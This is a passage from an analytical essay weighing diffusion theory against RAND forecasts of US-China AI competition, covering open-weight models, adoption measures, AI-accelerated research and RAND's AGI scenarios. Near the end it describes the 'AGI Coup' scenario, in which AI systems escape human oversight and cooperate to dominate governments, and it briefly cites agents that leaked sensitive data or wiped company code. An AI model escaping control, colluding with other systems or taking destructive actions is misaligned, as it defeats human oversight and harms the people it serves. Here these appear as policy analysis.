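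### RAND's opposite forecast

Pavel and colleagues, in RAND's 2023 paper, also disagree with Ding about those firms. They gave their experts four scenarios to criticise. In the first, American companies keep control of AI with little regulation. In the second, the US government, perhaps with allies, seizes control of computing power, algorithms and talent. In the third, the Chinese organisations Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough that surprises the world. In the fourth, governments, companies and universities from many countries develop AI together. The scenarios' historical comparisons are with the Apollo Program, the Manhattan Project and Sputnik, all concentrated state efforts, rather than with Britain or steam.

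The experts doubted that China would make the next breakthrough because they thought the United States was better at empowering private innovators. Pavel and colleagues wrote that China might still do well at integration, because it has a record of refining technology that others invented and because the Communist Party prefers to direct AI towards uses in society. They warned that the United States could fall behind in building complete working systems.

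RAND and Ding therefore disagree about which country will put inventions to use, though they agree about which will produce them. If diffusion theory is right, RAND's description of the two countries suggests that China will lead.

Ding's forecast is better supported, since he gives dated indicators and RAND gives an expert judgement with a short explanation. But the two may partly describe different things. A government can order AI into its weapons, ports and railways, and China might well do this faster. Ding is writing about millions of ordinary businesses that no ministry directs, and he found Chinese firms slow to adopt industrial software and smart sensors. Either country could be ahead in one kind of use and behind in the other.

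### What has happened since 2023

The United States still leads in invention, as both forecasts expected, but its lead has narrowed. In his Senate testimony, Ding said that China's language models were "years, not months" behind, repeating a judgement from an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a much closer race. Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap despite having less computing power, according to *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, a report on that paper in The News. By late 2026 the best Chinese open models were some months behind the leading American ones.

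Ding was wrong about the size of the gap, but it has shrunk, which fits his theory fairly well. He argues that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself for long, and Chinese firms have stayed near the frontier despite American export restrictions on advanced chips.

Most Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and adapt the models. Luong reports that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the largest such family there. In her account, wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. In a second loop, factories, warehouses and robots that use AI generate data for improving the models. This account is the closest match in the recent evidence to what RAND predicted, though it describes a mechanism and a government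 push more than a measured result.

In 2023, Ding thought China had an "implementation gap" because language models cost too much for small and medium-sized businesses to use. Cheaper models should also narrow that gap, but they don't directly address the shortage of people who can fit a model to a particular business.

American firms can use the cheap models too. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

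The two theories lead to opposite conclusions about this. Under leading-sector theory, China is winning market share but giving up the monopoly profits that are supposed to make market share valuable. Under diffusion theory, the gain goes to whoever uses the technology, so a Chinese model that makes an American delivery company more efficient adds to American productivity. The 100,000 models derived from Qwen are also poor evidence of diffusion within China, since many of their makers may be elsewhere. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen asked Ding whether dependence on foreign platforms could become a bottleneck, which is closer to the committee chairs' worry. Ding's theory barely covers the risk that a supplier might one day cut off updates or tamper with them.

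Downloads and adoption rates are weak evidence of economic gain. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast from the Brussels research institute ECIPE, Ding distinguishes casual use from intensive use that changes how an organisation works. An employee who plays around with ChatGPT is a casual user. Ding also counts as casual users the Chinese hospitals that announced they had integrated the Chinese model DeepSeek, which he says was "really just a publicity stunt".

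China's official targets have the same weakness. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A hospital that installed DeepSeek for publicity could count towards these targets just as much as one that had reorganised its wards around it.

A better measure, which Ding suggests in the ChinaTalk interview, is the number of years between a technology reaching 1% adoption in an early industry and reaching 50% in the median industry. This would keep a few fast-adopting sectors from being mistaken for the whole economy, although it still counts users rather than what they gain. Measuring the gains would require productivity data from the industries that buy AI, like the American and Japanese service-sector figures of the 1990s for computers. Ding expects no large effect on those industries'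 productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts fastest, so the main test of his forecast and RAND's is still to come.

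## Whether AI will follow the pattern of steam and electricity

Ding's forecast assumes that AI will share four features that steam and electricity more or less had: the gains take decades to arrive, wide use needs many skilled people, no country can keep the technology to itself, and the technology remains a tool of states and their firms. Any of these assumptions could be wrong for AI, and which countries benefit would depend on which assumption fails.

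### Decades or years

Electricity took about forty years to give American growth a major boost, largely because factories had to reorganise around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something similar of AI, a view they call "AI as Normal Technology". A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes, and a better model does little to speed that up. Narayanan (2026) defended this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, and argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He acknowledged that the framework could fail after a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

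Early workplace figures fit the view that AI's economic effects will come slowly. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI assists with between half an hour and three hours of work a week in many American jobs, and a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI tools raised productivity by 14%. If only the assisted hours became 14% more productive, output from a 40-hour week would rise by between 0.5/40 × 14% = 0.2% and 3/40 × 14% = 1%. At its peak, steam raised British output per worker by 1% in less than three years. But the productivity study dates from 2023, and models can now do far more.

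Spending on AI has also grown very quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, a fifteenfold increase over the two years, and has grown at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from a twentieth to half of the mechanical power in American factories. The comparison exaggerates AI's speed because its revenue started from a very low base, but the difference is still large.

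Todd thinks revenue probably understates what AI is worth to its users, because competition from open models keeps prices down. That may be right for many users, but others may pay for AI and gain little from it, like factory owners in the 1890s who bought one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts.

Some of those who expect very fast progress agree that today's models are hard to put to work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. He calls it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His camp disagrees with those who expect slower progress about how long this limitation will last.

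Firms are buying AI much faster than they bought electric motors, but nobody yet knows how long they will take to reorganise around it.

### Who supplies the skill

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and could spread by replicating itself. Ding does not answer the question in his reply. It is awkward for him because his theory centres on skill infrastructure.

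Earlier machines replaced skilled workers too. Ring spinning, for instance, removed the need for skilled mule operators. But people still had to install ring frames, repair them and adapt them to other mills, so mechanisation kept raising the demand for mechanics. AI might do the mechanic's job as well as the operator's. A software agent could keep a small firm's accounts and write the code that connects them to the firm's bank. A country with enough such agents would have less need to train people like Yuan Wenkai, the tally clerk who became an automation manager.

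Which country gains from this depends on who has access to the AI. If capable models are cheap and open, every country gets the equivalent of a large supply of engineers at about the same time. The American lead in universities then matters less, and so does the shortage of skills behind China's "diffusion deficit". If the best models run only in data centres that a few countries control, the supply of engineering skill will depend on chips and electricity, as it once depended on mechanics' institutes. The countries that control the data centres could also cut off everyone else's access, whereas Britain could not take back the skills of a French mechanic who had already learned the trade.

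CSET argued more broadly in 2021 that major inventions change the value of what countries already have. Railways did this for countries rich in the raw materials for steel, and machines that replace human thinking could do the same on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A large population might become less valuable. China's four-to-one population advantage over the United States, which Kang considers decisive, would matter less if computers did much of the work.

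So far AI has replaced only part of the need for skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among customer-support workers, the least experienced gained the most from AI, which suggests that it can stand in for some training. But firms still need people who can tell when an AI agent is going wrong. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson 2026), cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. The paper also lists cases in which agents leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code.

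Ding could say that skill infrastructure is changing its form again, from teaching people to build systems to teaching people to supervise them. That seems plausible for the next few years. But that argument would make the theory harder to test, because almost any useful training would then count as skill infrastructure.

### Whether an early lead can last

Pavel and colleagues think models will probably spread if their owners allow it, and some Chinese laboratories allow it by publishing their models' weights. This is the best reason to expect AI to spread abroad at least as fast as steam did.

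However, running the models takes advanced chips, which are much harder to copy than a steam engine. Pavel and colleagues leave open whether a country that follows closely behind the leader could catch up without enough computing power. A chip shortage would also slow ordinary use, since every firm that relies on a model needs computing power to run it. But the United States cannot impose such a shortage alone, because the supply chain runs through allies such as Japan and South Korea, and Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips.

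AI that speeds up AI research is a more serious challenge to Ding's theory. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that automated research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. The first country to automate AI research might then extend its lead instead of losing it. Machine tools also helped make better machine tools, but engineers still had to design them.

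The best evidence that research is already speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on a benchmark index had sped up by a factor of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

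The size of the effect is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The findings are also limited as a basis for forecasts about nations, because METR studied one company and so can't show whether the leaders are pulling away or their rivals are speeding up too.

Suppose one country is six months ahead when its rate of progress doubles. The table gives the position a year later, measuring progress in years of work at the old rate.

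| What the follower does | Gap in progress | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old rate | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| Doubles its rate on reaching the level at which the leader did | 1 year | 6 months |
| Doubles its rate at the same time as the leader | 0.5 years | 3 months |

A follower that never speeds up falls further behind every year. One that has to build its own research systems stays six months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. A follower that can download or rent the leader's systems ends up less than six months behind. An acceleration therefore produces a lasting lead only if the leader can keep its methods, or the chips needed to use them, away from others.

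Anthropic seems to believe that secrecy helps. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A firm would act this way if rivals could copy its methods once they knew them. Secrecy can delay copying, but the history of steam gives little reason to think it can prevent copying for decades.

Forecasters disagree about how far the acceleration will go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the more sceptical forecaster, puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Even Erdil's figure is uncomfortably high for a forecast based on steam and electricity,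 because such an explosion within about two years would have no close precedent.

Being first might still not be enough. Ding has compared the creation of very advanced AI to a sprint and its adoption to a marathon that starts at the sprint's finish line. Jackson builds on this by subtracting the harm from accidents and disruption from the benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each of two countries benefits of 10 a year. The first country starts at once but loses 4 a year to accidents, so it nets 6. The second starts two years later and loses only 1, so it nets 9. After six years both have accumulated 36, and from then on the late starter is ahead. The example assumes that the yearly benefits stay level. If the first country can use its AI to build better AI, its benefits grow and the second may never catch up.

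### Whether AI stays a tool of states

Both leading-sector theory and diffusion theory are about which country will gain from a technology. The 2025 report by Pavel and colleagues also considers futures in which no country gains. RAND's 2023 paper had touched on this possibility with its remark that AI could itself become an actor.

Pavel and colleagues assumed that artificial general intelligence is possible and would transform the world. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. The eight resulting scenarios differ in whether one actor leads development or several race closely, and in who gains power.

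| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies adopt AI quickly and deny rivals the chips | *The New '90s*: Washington controls AI directly and rivals fall years behind in using it |
| US adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: China reaches rough parity and an arms race follows | *Authoritarian Advantage*: China leads in using AI across society and exports surveillance systems |
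| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: cheap AI strengthens companies, criminals and other non-state groups | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems escape human control and dominate world politics |
| Development stops or slows | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, on which both sides cheat | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and risks war |

Britain appears in this scheme as a possible parallel for *The New '90s*, where an early lead lets one country project power around the world. In that scenario the American government decides against spreading AI widely, because AI is better for attack than defence. Ding draws nearly the opposite lesson from Britain, that wide use of a technology brings power. The scenario closest to his theory is *Authoritarian Advantage*, although China benefits in that scenario.

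The scenario in *The AGI Coup* requires AI systems to pursue goals their makers did not intend, human oversight to fail, and the systems to cooperate well enough to overcome governments. Pavel and colleagues also describe a quieter route, in which people hand over one function after another because AI performs it more efficiently. The country that adopts AI most widely could then also be the most exposed. Steam and electricity posed no comparable danger, so diffusion theory does not treat wide use as a risk.

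The report gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and it acknowledges that relying mainly on AI experts may have tilted them towards technical factors. But it shows that a forecast of which country will lead in productivity depends on governments keeping control of the technology their economies have adopted.

### Whether societies have time to adjust

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the race for better models distracts from what decides national success. RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) summarises his argument that the challenge of the AI era is social and not strictly technological. The report draws on earlier historical work, including *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* by Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, which lists seven characteristics of successful nations: ambition and willpower, a unified identity, shared opportunity, an active state, effective institutions,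 a willingness to learn and adapt, and diversity and pluralism.

In a podcast from RAND (2026), Mazarr applies this to Britain. French scientists did as much as British ones to advance many industrial inventions, he says, but Britain had more private capital, a society friendlier to entrepreneurs, and networks of engineers who tried out the new machines. This is close to Ding's account, but Mazarr adds a stage that Ding leaves out. Britain spent 50 or 75 years on reforms of child labour, working conditions, the environment and politics, which limited the damage industry did. He warns that with AI "we don't have that much time" for such reforms.

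He worries that AI could make a few people and firms very powerful while everyone else loses jobs, confidence or the habit of thinking for themselves. A country might then look stronger by some measures while its society grew more divided. He thinks the outcome depends on choices, such as whether schools use AI to extend what students can do or let it think for them.

The British dates support only part of this. Mazarr places the reform movements between the 1830s and the end of the century, but Britain was already in the lead when they began, so they may have helped it remain stable but cannot explain how it took the lead. The seven characteristics are also hard to identify in advance. Mazarr says of a learning and adapting society that "you kind of recognize it when you see it", and Wei and Solingen found much the same difficulty with skill infrastructure.

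How urgent the reforms are depends on how quickly AI is adopted. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) themselves expect the effect on world politics to take longer than some enthusiasts claim. But the disruption could arrive well before the gains, since a firm can lay people off long before it learns to use AI well.

### What each view recommends

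A government that expects a lasting first-mover lead should move quickly to fund frontier research, protect its laboratories from theft and restrict exports of advanced chips. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to artificial general intelligence. Those who thought the technology gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

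This policy carries a risk even if the belief behind it is wrong. In *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, China acts because it expects to fall behind permanently, partly because it has been denied chips. Pavel and colleagues point out that beliefs about what AI can do, more than its actual abilities, could drive such a conflict.

Diffusion theory supports policies that promote training and adoption. Ding favours the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law that also subsidises chip factories, and thinks policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China. Mittelsteadt makes a similar historical argument in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, but wants support for both adoption and frontier research. Mazarr's recommendations in RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026) include AI skills throughout society, more expertise in government, less bureaucracy and uses of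 AI that widen opportunity. He expects states, local governments, charities and firms to do more of this than the federal government, beginning with two to five years of experiments in schools.

Many of the policies the two views recommend are compatible. The United States can restrict chip exports and train technicians at the same time, and both views favour attracting foreign talent. The policies conflict where keeping AI from rivals also keeps it from domestic users. Limits on open models would deprive American firms of cheap tools, and direct government control of the kind in *The New '90s* would slow adoption by design.

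Politics may favour the first-mover policies anyway. Drezner doubts that politicians will invest in gains that arrive decades later. Ding adds that diffusion benefits many scattered groups, whereas support for a leading industry benefits fewer and less diverse ones. A chip company knows what a subsidy is worth to it and can lobby for one, but the small manufacturers who would gain from better-trained technicians are much harder to organise.
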